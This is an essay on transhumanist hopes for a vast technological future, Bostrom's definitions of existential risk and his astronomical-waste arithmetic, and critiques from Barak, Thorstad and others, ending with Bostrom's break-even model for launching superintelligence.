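# Transhumanist and Futurist Views on a Long Technological Future, and Whether Avoiding Extinction Is Common Ground

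## What transhumanists mean by a great future and why they value it

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, mind and body. Its adherents began writing down shared principles in the late 1980s. Many of them hope for a great future, meaning a very long, technologically advanced one that is many times larger and better than the present. This hope has influenced the younger field of existential risk, which studies dangers that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), who had helped write the transhumanists' declaration of 1998, gave the field its first definition in *Existential Risks*.

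Many people who favour technology do not share the transhumanist hope for a great future. Some distrust long-range plans, some put living people first, and some would let machines take humanity's place. A common reply is that these disagreements matter little for preventing extinction, since almost any aim needs someone to pursue it. Whether that is right depends partly on what transhumanists want humanity to survive for, which they have been unusually explicit about.

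### The futures that transhumanists describe

Max More wrote *The Extropian Principles* (1998) as president of the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organisation. He uses "extropy" to mean the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and extropians want to increase it. They seek greater intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and expansion into the universe, and they regard present-day humans as a transitional stage between animal ancestors and a posthuman future. Transhumanists use "posthuman" for beings whose capacities far exceed those of any human now alive. The transhumanist organisation Humanity+, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, describes More's principles as the first comprehensive and explicit statement of transhumanism.

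More wanted what he called an "extropia" rather than a utopia with a fixed design. An extropia is an open framework in which people form whatever institutions they like and keep revising them. He thought social reform should happen piecemeal and by consent. A later version, *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), dropped expansion into the universe from its one-paragraph summary of "perpetual progress" but kept it further down as something likely to happen. On this view, space is somewhere for progress to continue, and the value lies in individuals who keep improving themselves, without a final state to measure them against.

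Twenty-two people, including More and Bostrom, wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* together (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). In the version that the board of Humanity+ adopted in 2009, they look forward to overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to planet Earth. They also warn that not all change is progress, and that some realistic scenarios lead to the loss of most or all of what people value. Their concern extends to animals and any future artificial minds, and they want individuals to have wide choice over which enhancements to use, if any.

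The Declaration lists reducing existential risk as an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding. But the same sentence also lists preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering and improving human foresight, without ranking these goals. Someone could sign the Declaration and still think that curing Alzheimer's disease should come first.

Bostrom (2008) gives the most vivid description in *Letter from Utopia*, a short piece of fiction in which a posthuman being writes to a present-day reader as that reader's possible future self. The being urges three transformations. The first is to secure life, chiefly by defeating ageing and later by moving minds to something more durable than a body. The letter-writer holds that any death before the heat death of the universe is premature if the life is good. The second is to expand cognition. Bostrom argues that a species without an ear for music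 would not know what it was missing, and that humans may similarly lack the faculties for other goods as valuable as music. The third is to elevate well-being by removing misery and making possible forms of enjoyment that no human brain can now support.

The core value in Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* is the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living. He argues that some of the best ones may lie beyond what present humans have the faculties to experience or even imagine. To make that exploration possible, he calls for global security, technological progress and wide access to the results.

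The *Letter* makes two different appeals. The first is to the reader's own interest, since you could live this way if the technology arrives in time. The second is made on behalf of beings who do not exist yet, some of them children and some artificial persons, who ask the reader to help them come into existence. A person may be moved by the first appeal and not at all by the second. The letter-writer also conveys some urgency, saying that guilt in Utopia is the knowledge that its inhabitants could have created it sooner. But Bostrom also advises restraint in engineering paradise until people have the wisdom for it.

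### Existential risk is wider than extinction

Bostrom arrived at the idea of existential risk by sorting dangers according to how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks are the worst category, both global and terminal. He defines them as risks that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A ten-year Nazi-style empire would be horrible, but it falls outside the definition because humanity could recover from it.

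He then divided the disasters into four kinds, with names that allude to T. S. Eliot. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as the release of an engineered virus. In a "crunch", people live on but never develop into posthumans, for instance because civilisation collapses after the easily mined coal and oil have gone, or because a world government stops technological progress for good. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom's example is a single upload (a mind copied from a brain to a computer) that makes itself powerful enough to stop everyone else from doing the same. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and permanently loses the things that people value, perhaps because competition rewards colonists who spend everything on sending out more colonists.

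Only a bang has to involve extinction. In a crunch, billions of people may still be alive, and they may be happy. If humanity lived contentedly for a million years at today's level of technology and then could go no further, that would be an existential disaster on Bostrom's terms. The transhumanist ideal is therefore part of his definition, which someone who reads the phrase "existential risk" in a policy document would probably not guess. Bostrom put the total chance of existential disaster at 25 per cent or more, as a subjective opinion, but he thought crunches much less probable than bangs. Including crunches therefore had little effect on his practical advice, though it has a larger effect on who can accept the goal of avoiding existential disaster.

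He acknowledged that this judgment depends on values, since nobody can say which futures are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable. He also noted a problem that he left unsolved. If a desirable future has to include most of the people now alive, then even a perfectly smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would count as a disaster, because almost all of them would have died before it happened.

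In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reworded the definition. An existential risk now had to threaten either the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent loss of most of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes an extinction that comes after humanity has done what it could, and "desirable" makes the definition's value judgement explicit.

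Neither wording mentions the human species. In a 2023 article for Salon, the philosopher Émile Torres, a sharp political critic of transhumanism, defines terminal extinction as the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not anything follows, and final extinction as the same disappearance with no successors. If every family gradually turned itself into a new posthuman species, that would be terminal extinction only. If a plague killed everyone and left no heirs of any kind, that would be both terminal and final extinction. Torres points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that people who mean different things by "extinction" can reach conflicting conclusions about which future is best.

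The word "humanity" is similarly ambiguous. According to the philosophical paper *'Humanity'*, whether and how we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we take humanity to mean, which depends on what we value about humans. Someone who values reason and love wherever they occur will count different events as losses than someone who values the species.

The table applies these terms to five possible outcomes.

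| Outcome | Terminal extinction | Final extinction | Existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plague kills everyone and no successors exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All humans gradually become posthumans, who flourish | Yes | No | No |
| Humans live on for a million years and can never advance | No | No | Yes |
| A permanent tyranny wastes most of what people could achieve | No | No | Yes |
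| A nuclear war kills billions, and civilisation recovers fully | No | No | No |

Someone who cares only about the species' survival would object to the first two outcomes but might tolerate the third. Bostrom's definition treats the first and third as bad, but not the second.

### How Bostrom argues from empty space to safety

A great future is attractive because life in it would be good, but the argument that made it an overriding moral concern is about how much good life it would contain. That argument depends on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing. A couple who have a happy child therefore improve the world by the whole of that child's happiness. The person-affecting view holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so a couple who decide not to have the child wrong nobody, since nobody misses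 out.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by arguing that while stars shine on empty space, every year that humanity fails to collect their energy permanently wastes resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. One published estimate, based on the rate at which entropy increases, puts the loss in our supercluster of galaxies at at least 10⁴⁶ lives for each century of delay. Bostrom sets this estimate aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

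His own estimate takes four figures. The Virgo Supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might extract 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star and a planet-sized computer near it. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. Simulating enough of an environment for a mind to have normal experiences would add little to the cost. The sum then runs as follows:

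- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second = 10⁵⁵ operations per second in all.
- 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind = 10³⁸ minds running at once.
- If each simulated life lasts about a century, that makes 10³⁸ lives per century.
- A century has 100 × 365.25 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.16 × 10⁹.
- 10³⁸ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁸ lives for each second of delay.

Bostrom gives the last figure as about 10²⁹, which is correct to the nearest power of ten. He later writes of "more than" 10²⁹ lives, which is too high by a factor of about three, but this doesn't affect his argument. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, he also gives an estimate for biological humans. Assuming 10¹⁰ of them around an average star, he gets 10²³ people at a time and over ten trillion potential lives lost per second.

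Bostrom argues that preventing extinction matters more than settling space sooner. If each second of delay loses ten trillion potential lives, bringing settlement forward even slightly would seem to do more good than any ordinary charity. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction would lose all of it.

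He writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, but he doesn't show the calculation. If a settled universe would produce the same value every year for *T* years, and the chance of getting there is *p*, the expected value is *p* × *T*. Raising that chance by one percentage point at the same time as delaying settlement by *D* years changes the expected value to (*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *D*). The two values are equal when *D* = 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01). If *T* is one billion years and success is almost certain, *D* is about 10 million years. If the chance of success is a half, *D* is nearly 20 million, and a longer *T* raises it further. On the same assumptions, a century's delay is worth accepting for any increase in the chance of success greater than one in ten million, provided that the delay does not itself add danger.

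So Bostrom tells utilitarians, who judge acts by the total wellbeing they produce, that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk, whereas the Declaration does not rank the items on its list. He argues that people who count friendship, noble character or beauty as parts of a good life can still reach his conclusion, as long as they value many good lives more than a few and don't give lives much less weight for being distant in time.

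Bostrom argues in the same paper that a person-affecting utilitarian should have different priorities. If nobody now alive will see the settled universe, sudden extinction is bad because it takes an average of perhaps forty years from each of six billion people (the population at the time), a total of 240 billion years of life. He ranks this loss with poverty, hunger and disease, as very important but not completely dominating. But if there is even a 1 per cent chance that medicine will keep some people now alive living until the benefits arrive, those people have an enormous amount to gain. Speed then matters again, because they have to survive long enough to benefit, and one has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe. A reader of the *Letter* who responded only to its first appeal faces the same tradeoff.

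Many later readers have taken the paper as support for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist might, for example, back a treaty on engineered pathogens chiefly for the sake of people born after the year 3000. Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from expanding into space late, but writers in this context usually mean the loss from failing to expand at all, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The shift is understandable, since Bostrom had argued that delay hardly matters.

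### What the argument needs

Dividing the number of future lives by ten billion would not change the advice to put safety before speed, because the number cancels out of that comparison. The argument depends instead on a set of assumptions about value and about the future, and a person can reject any one of them without turning against technology.

Bostrom's argument works only if additional lives count. Someone with a person-affecting view can want cures for ageing, cheap energy and enhanced minds for the people who exist, and see no loss in the 10³⁸ people who never come to exist. Bostrom acknowledges this by giving people with that view separate advice. This is probably the most common reason for rejecting the argument, and people who reject it for this reason can still be as enthusiastic about technology as More is.

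The future also has to be good on balance. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly suppose that most lives are worth living even now, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally favourable conditions. But it might not provide them. His shrieks and whimpers are futures in which powerful civilisations fail to do the good they could, and he had written a year earlier that the shrieks "appear to have substantial probability". In that paper he also remarked that calling a bang a disaster presupposes that being alive is no worse than not existing. Someone who welcomes vaccines and washing machines can accept that for the present world and still be unsure whether it would hold across 10¹³ stars. Someone confident that the distant future will be bad would find it harder to keep supporting the technologies that would bring it about.

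The future also has to last a very long time. The calculation above set *T* at a billion years, and without something of that size the case for accepting very long delays disappears. Surviving the present century is not enough if equally dangerous centuries keep coming, a point the philosopher David Thorstad has developed in a model of recurring risk. Someone can expect technology to do a great deal of good for a few thousand years and still consider a billion-year civilisation a fantasy.

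People must also be able to affect the outcome and to tell whether they are making it better or worse. Bostrom's argument requires only a slight effect on the odds, but an effect has no expected value if people can't tell whether it helps or harms. More's preference for piecemeal reform has something in common with this doubt. If grand plans for complex systems have surprising results, a plan for the next billion years should have many. Someone who thinks this way can support better batteries and hospitals, whose results are visible, but not attempts to direct the future of the species.

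Bostrom's conclusion depends on two further conditions, which he treats more briefly. The first concerns discounting, the practice of giving future benefits less weight the further off they are. He says his conclusion would still hold with some discounting, and he may be right if the discount fades away over time. But at a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, 10³⁸ lives that begin 10,000 years from now weigh less than a single life today. The second condition is a willingness to follow expected value even when it favours a tiny chance of an astronomical good over a near-certain ordinary one. Many people who are comfortable with the total view in everyday cases balk at this, and they are not obviously confused.

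### Surviving and reaching a great future are separate aims

Wanting humanity to survive is different from wanting it to reach a great future. People might survive indefinitely on one planet without ever reaching such a future. If "humanity" means the species, a great future does not strictly require humanity's survival either, because its inhabitants might all be posthumans.

Survival and a great future are easy to confuse as goals because final extinction defeats both. When Bostrom writes that we should reduce existential risk, he wants to maximise the probability that space settlement will eventually occur, and he treats survival as the main condition for it. His 2013 paper offers a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule has the advantage that people need only agree on what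 counts as a catastrophe, which for Bostrom includes permanent stagnation, and not on what the best future looks like.

In his estimate for biological humans, there are 10¹³ stars and each supports 10¹⁰ people. A humanity that lasted as long as the stars but never left the solar system would support one ten-trillionth of the people it could have, which on the total view is closer in value to extinction than to success.

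Much practical work, such as tracking asteroids, helps both people who want humanity to survive and those who want it to settle the supercluster. But the two goals would conflict over a permanent worldwide ban on every dangerous technology, including those that space settlement requires, if the ban raised the chance of human survival from 80 to 95 per cent. Anyone who cares only about survival would have a strong reason to support it. By Bostrom's definitions, the ban would be a deliberate existential catastrophe, of the kind he calls a crunch, so he would have to reject it and accept the 20 per cent risk that everyone dies.

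## Friends of technology who do not aim at the far future

Many people who like technology but do not hope for a great future would, like Bostrom, reject a permanent worldwide ban on dangerous technology, but for different reasons. They would say that nobody should have the power to bind everyone who will ever live, and that people living under such a power forever might not be glad to have been saved.

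The supporters of technology discussed here want better medicine, cheaper energy and faster computers, and most of them want humanity to go on. But they decline to plan for a civilisation that lasts a billion years, or to let its value outweigh everything else. Their reasons have little in common, so a reply to one often does not address the others.

### Freedom and impermanence

Some friends of technology argue that history is unpredictable. If nobody can foresee what people in the year 3000 will need, a plan that binds those people will probably bind them to a mistake. Enforcing it would also take enormous and lasting power. So they oppose authoritarian attempts to secure the future, even when the threat is real.

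They may add that many fates are worse than death. This is a claim about value, and it could be true even if the future were perfectly predictable. For someone who loves privacy, friendship and free speech, giving them all up to survive defeats the purpose of surviving. Bostrom partly agrees, since he counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. But he weighs such losses against the future inhabitants of a whole supercluster, while people of this outlook are thinking of the ways of life they know.

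Transhumanists usually treat death as an enemy to defeat, whereas these friends of technology find it normal and a little sad. They think it is good to save lives and to work on things that will outlast them, but they take mortality for granted. They feel the same way about civilisations. In their view, dark ages and collapses have happened before and will probably happen again, and a good century is still good even if a bad one follows it.

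This leads to a warning that people who cannot accept endings may destroy what they wanted to save. Suppose a group sets out to protect a humane culture and decides that only total control will keep it safe. It watches everyone, silences its critics and raises a generation that has known nothing else. The culture survives in some form, but without the qualities that made the group want to protect it. It is hard to say how often fear of loss corrupts people in this way, and plenty of people who fear death do nothing harmful in response.

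Accepting transience does not justify indifference to a preventable end, though. A man of forty who accepts that he will die still wears a seat belt and expects a doctor to treat his pneumonia. Extinction also differs from a dark age. After the western Roman Empire fell, people went on farming and copying books, and their descendants founded universities, but extinction would leave nobody to start again. So a person at peace with the end of her own civilisation can consistently want to stop a plague that would kill everyone in 2040, though she would not accept every means of stopping it and would reject permanent control.

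People can also separate how they feel about a danger from what they think society should do about it. *You will be OK*, a post for readers frightened by artificial intelligence, argues that companies and societies should worry about doom as long as its probability is clearly above zero, but that individuals should spend most of their time not worrying as long as it is clearly below one.

### What nobody can predict or measure

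In *Why I am not a longtermist*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) gives reasons that don't depend on accepting death. Many of them concern the use of precise numerical estimates. Bostrom once claimed that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do as much good as saving a billion people a hundred billion times over. Barak compares this to reporting a measurement to three significant digits when the instrument is accurate to only one. He thinks people can estimate the probability of events decades away to an order of magnitude at best. He adds that if someone combined a thousand experts' estimates of existential risk, what one expert had for breakfast could change the result by more than 0.001 per cent.

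Bostrom values a reduction in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, at 10²⁰ lives. If the breakfast changed the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 10⁻⁵, that change would be worth 10³⁵ lives at the same rate.

I find it hard to defend the tiny probabilities against Barak's objection, but it has less force against large ones. People can know that cutting a nuclear arsenal from 10,000 warheads to 2,000 probably makes the world safer without knowing by how much. Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed only requires comparing a whole percentage point of risk with some years of delay. The objection applies best to someone who claims that a particular donation lowers the risk by one part in 10²⁰ and then multiplies.

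Barak also doubts that people can improve what they cannot measure. A probability cannot be observed directly, so someone trying to make a catastrophe in 2300 less likely never learns whether the work is helping. He recommends finding proxies, even imperfect ones, such as carbon emissions or the number of nuclear warheads. Computer scientists made great progress by judging algorithms on their worst cases, although that is an imperfect measure of how useful an algorithm is. A reader of his post objected that people improve marriages without measuring them. That is true, but a spouse can give feedback that the people of 2300 cannot.

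He thinks that work on long-term dangers succeeds only when it also brings progress in the short term. He writes that most researchers believe modern humans outcompeted the Neanderthals through better tools and social organisation, so whatever might have saved the Neanderthals would also have improved their lives at the time. He can imagine that, given the danger of nuclear war, humanity would have done better to stop the scientific revolution and stay in the Middle Ages. But no society could have carried out such a plan, whereas people can dismantle warheads one at a time.

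In one passage Barak's argument rests on more than the limits of what people can know. Some longtermists argue that a person's distance from us in time matters no more than distance in space. He replies that we should care less about beings too far away for us to observe. The same reader asked whether people on Jupiter would then matter less than people on Earth. Barak's position would be easier to defend if he said only that nobody can tell how to help such distant beings, which could be true even if they matter just as much.

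Barak still takes extinction seriously. He calls seed banks, asteroid monitoring, vaccine platforms and nuclear disarmament essential. He expects most people to agree that we should act if someone makes a convincing case that humanity faces total destruction soon, whether extinction is twice as bad as the death of half the world or "a zillion times worse". *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* similarly holds that thoughtful short-termists and longtermists rarely differ in practice. When Barak reposted his essay on the forum LessWrong, he added that he meant its closing advice mostly for technical people. Governments would find it harder to follow because they have to decide how much to spend on protection against events that may never happen.

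Lock-in is an important exception to the claim that nobody can predictably affect the distant future. A lock-in is an event after which people can hardly change the values or institutions that govern the future. Attempts at it have often failed. The Nazis' proclaimed thousand-year empire, for example, lasted twelve years. But someone who doubts that people can do predictable good more than a century ahead might still accept that a bad lock-in within the next century is worth preventing.

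Extinction is the clearest case of a lasting effect, because nobody would be left to reverse it. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* argues that longtermists should therefore concentrate on extinction, since few other actions have predictable effects on the very distant future. People can prevent a plague without knowing what their descendants will do with their lives. Such ignorance is a bigger problem for more ambitious projects like *Better Futures*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) wants to help achieve a "truly great" future as well as avoid catastrophe.

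The possibility of lock-in is also a problem for people who want to leave the future free. If somebody is likely to establish a permanent world government by 2100, leaving the future alone means letting that person decide it. People who value liberty would then need some long-range plans of their own, if only to keep later choices open. If no lock-in is coming, they can work on present problems without neglecting future liberty. Deciding between these approaches requires a forecast, which is a difficulty for those who distrust forecasts.

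### Doubts about the good outcome

A person may also feel little enthusiasm for a future in which the transhumanists' hopes come true, artificial minds surpass human ones and nobody dies. Someone who loves writing, explaining things, learning a craft and being useful to her friends may think that each of these would lose its point. Friends who now ring her about a leaking tap or a failing marriage would ask a machine instead. She doubts that whatever replaced these things would be as good, or that anyone could go back if it were not. She may put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 or 20 per cent and be very anxious about it, but she also dreads much of what could happen if it does not.

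Optimists reply that the industrial revolution also ended a way of life, and few people would now choose to live in the Middle Ages. They add that people are good at inventing difficulties to overcome, and that chess players kept playing after computers beat them. These replies only partly answer the concern. Some people who lost their livelihoods to the first factories died before families like theirs saw the benefits. A chess player still has an opponent who wants a game, but a doctor whose patients no longer need her has lost something that a hobby may not replace. It would help if enthusiasts built their new world somewhere else and let others choose whether to join, because much of the distress comes from having no say in the change.

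Transhumanists sometimes lose their faith, for two separate reasons. Some may conclude that advanced AI will more probably lead to a bad world than a good one, perhaps simply because present trends continue. Others may come to fear death less. If someone starts to think of the self as a story the mind constructs, the old person who will die in fifty years may seem only loosely connected to them, and that death becomes less frightening. They might still like to live for centuries in a decent world. A critic could call this change a mistake, since learning that money is a convention gives nobody a reason to be careless with their wages. But if the person's feelings have changed, Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* will appeal less to their own interest in becoming posthuman.

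Other people care a good deal about later generations but want the future to be good rather than long or big. They think ending misery is much more urgent than creating additional happy people. They also do not think humanity is so admirable that it ought to fill the galaxy, since it lets people die of hunger and keeps billions of animals in factory farms. They would work to prevent a permanent tyranny or a collapse into starvation. They would be disappointed by a future in which everyone stayed on Earth and watched television all day, but they would not make sacrifices now to avert it. Under Bostrom's definition, that future is an existential catastrophe if humanity can never advance beyond it. People with this outlook can therefore share his fear of plagues and tyrants but reject his goal of avoiding existential catastrophe as he defines it.

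Techno-humanism is closer to the transhumanist view. Its supporters admire what technology and free markets have done for health and wealth, but they worry that war, exploitation and accidents grow in scale along with our tools. They want people to understand institutions, communities and values as well as they understand machines. They also find transhumanism too individualist, because relationships give most people's lives their meaning.

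Techno-humanists do not dismiss a future among the stars, but they distrust arguments that treat it as outweighing everything else, since people have used appeals to an immense future good to justify concentrated power and atrocities. They would therefore be extremely careful about overriding long-tested principles, such as free speech, to reach that future. Their disagreement with optimists who want to go faster is mostly about the order of steps. For example, a techno-humanist might want strong safeguards against engineered pathogens before the tools for making such pathogens become cheap, while an optimist might expect the safeguards to follow.

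### How constant danger shrinks the future

A longtermist could answer much of this by saying that preventing extinction still comes first because the possible future is so large. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges that answer. He finds that preventing extinction may be much less valuable than it seems, even if we count additional lives in full, follow expected value, and give distant centuries the same weight as this one.

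He begins with a simple model that he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and in each century humanity runs the same risk, *r*, of dying out. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

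At a risk of 20 per cent a century, this comes to 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the entire future is worth four centuries like the present one. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999 centuries, which is still far from a billion years. The chance of surviving another million years at that risk is about one in 22,000. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to be about one in ten million per century.

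Now suppose someone halves the risk in this century but leaves every later century as dangerous as before. If the risk was 20 per cent, the chance of surviving the century rises by ten percentage points. Survival secures this century, worth *v*, and a future worth another 4*v*, so the gain is 0.1 × 5*v*, or half the value of one century. If the risk was only 2 per cent, halving it adds just one percentage point, but survival secures 50*v*. The gain is 0.01 × 50*v*, again half the value of one century.

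Cutting this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century. The expected gain is therefore *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk. Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than *v*, which is large but not astronomical. A project that cut the risk by one trillionth would gain a trillionth of a century's value, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

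In the simple model, a higher existential risk makes no difference to the value of cutting it by a given fraction, and in most of Thorstad's other models it makes the cut less valuable. This is an odd result for people who campaign against existential risk, because they often begin by stressing how high it is. In a blog post also called *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad writes that many parties to the debate may have been arguing on behalf of their opponents.

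One might object that later centuries could be much better than this one. If value grows steadily, so that the second century is worth twice as much as the first and the third three times as much, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk gains 0.5*v* when the risk is 20 per cent and 50*v* when it is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5*v* and 49,950*v*. If humanity spreads through space in all directions and value grows with the cube, they are 60.5*v* and about 75 million *v*. Growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk far more for someone who thinks the risk is small than for someone who thinks it is large.

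Assuming that we can make every future century safer at once does not help the pessimist much either. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by 10 per cent in every century gains five-ninths of *v*, and even a 90 per cent cut gains only 45*v*.

Some friends of technology expect civilisation to last a few more centuries, until a war or an engineered disease destroys it, and they want those centuries to go well. For them, a cure for malaria next year is a large part of what there is to gain. Others point out that living things have copied themselves for billions of years, so a very long future has a precedent. But civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and that shorter history may be the better guide to how long it will last.

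### If the danger soon falls

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad uses "time of perils hypothesis" for the claim that existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets acquiring the power to destroy themselves, and some learning to control it in time.

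Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and the next, and 0.01 per cent in every century after that. The chance of reaching safety is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, raises that chance to 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6 per cent. The safe future is worth 9,999*v*, so the extra 1.6 percentage points add about 160*v*. In the simple model, the same cut added only 0.1*v*.

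The table gives Thorstad's results for the same 10 per cent cut, with a risk of 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1 per cent | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01 per cent | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

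So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and will probably live a long and happy life if she survives, so she should do a lot to survive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to enjoy the time he has.

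Sagan and Ord hope that the danger will fall this far as humanity becomes wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and he doubts that the improvements we can foresee are large enough. For example, if greater unity among nations led a country with 5 per cent of the world's people to act for all of them, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. That might make safety twenty times as important to it, but he thinks the pessimist needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

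Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument is that as people become richer, additional consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since people who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, although each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.

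Space settlement would protect humanity against disasters confined to one planet. It would help most with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six. Settlements a few light years apart might have years to prepare for a threat from elsewhere, but they are many millennia away. Until then, a group able to kill everyone on Earth with an engineered virus could probably get it to Mars too.

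Thorstad concludes that these arguments give the hypothesis little support. The longtermist's case may survive this, because it needs only a modest chance that the hypothesis is true. If someone gives a 10 per cent chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent, the 10 per cent cut still gains about 16*v* in expectation. If she gives a 1 per cent chance to a later risk of one in ten million, it gains about 1,600*v*. To avoid concluding that the cut is so valuable, she has to be nearly certain that the risk will not fall so far, or refuse to let such a speculative estimate decide what she does. Barak would probably say that nobody can tell whether the right probability is 1 per cent or a thousandth of that.

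Thorstad leaves aside another route to safety, in which artificial intelligence puts civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is close to what people who refuse to bind humanity fear most, but Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is one reason somebody might consider it. The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing individuals and states from using them. If anyone with a year of biology and a kitchen could make a virus that kills most of humanity, Barak's method of making small improvements and measuring the results would fail, because there might be no chance to correct the first serious error.

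Nobody knows whether such an invention is possible, and a government powerful enough to watch every home could also become a permanent tyranny. But if a free world faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century and a closely watched one faced 0.1 per cent, then by the simple model the free world could expect four more centuries and the watched world 999. On the total view, the watched world is better as long as each of its centuries is worth more than about 0.4 per cent of a free one. Someone who thinks that life under permanent surveillance is worse than no life at all will refuse it however long it lasts. Someone who thinks it merely much worse than freedom needs another reason to refuse, such as a right not to be ruled this way or a special concern for the people now alive.

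## Putting people alive today first

Special concern for people now alive can make someone very cautious about extinction, which would kill them all, but it can also lead someone to accept an enormous risk of it. Everyone alive today will die anyway, most of them from age-related diseases. If a new technology might end ageing and might also kill everyone, refusing it saves nobody for long. So a person can think extinction terrible and still take the gamble, just as a patient with a failing heart can dread dying in surgery and still agree to the operation.

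Bostrom touched on this in *Astronomical Waste*, where he gave separate advice to people with a person-affecting view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. Superintelligence is, roughly, artificial intelligence that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Bostrom is answering writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and others who would halt indefinitely over a one-in-ten chance of that. He points out that 170,000 people die every day without it. He thinks launching it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

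### The break-even risk

His first model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. Let *L*₀ be the years of life that an average person has left without the technology, and *L*₁ the years left if it works. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Without it, people can expect *L*₀ more years. With it, they can expect (1 − *x*) × *L*₁, because the other branch gives them nothing. The gamble lengthens the average life when:

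(1 − *x*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, which is the same as *x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For *L*₁ he supposes that new medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

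If the technology also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The 97 per cent therefore comes almost entirely from the size of the assumed benefit. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom said he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" based on this model. He meant only to show that life expectancy rises even at high levels of risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite.

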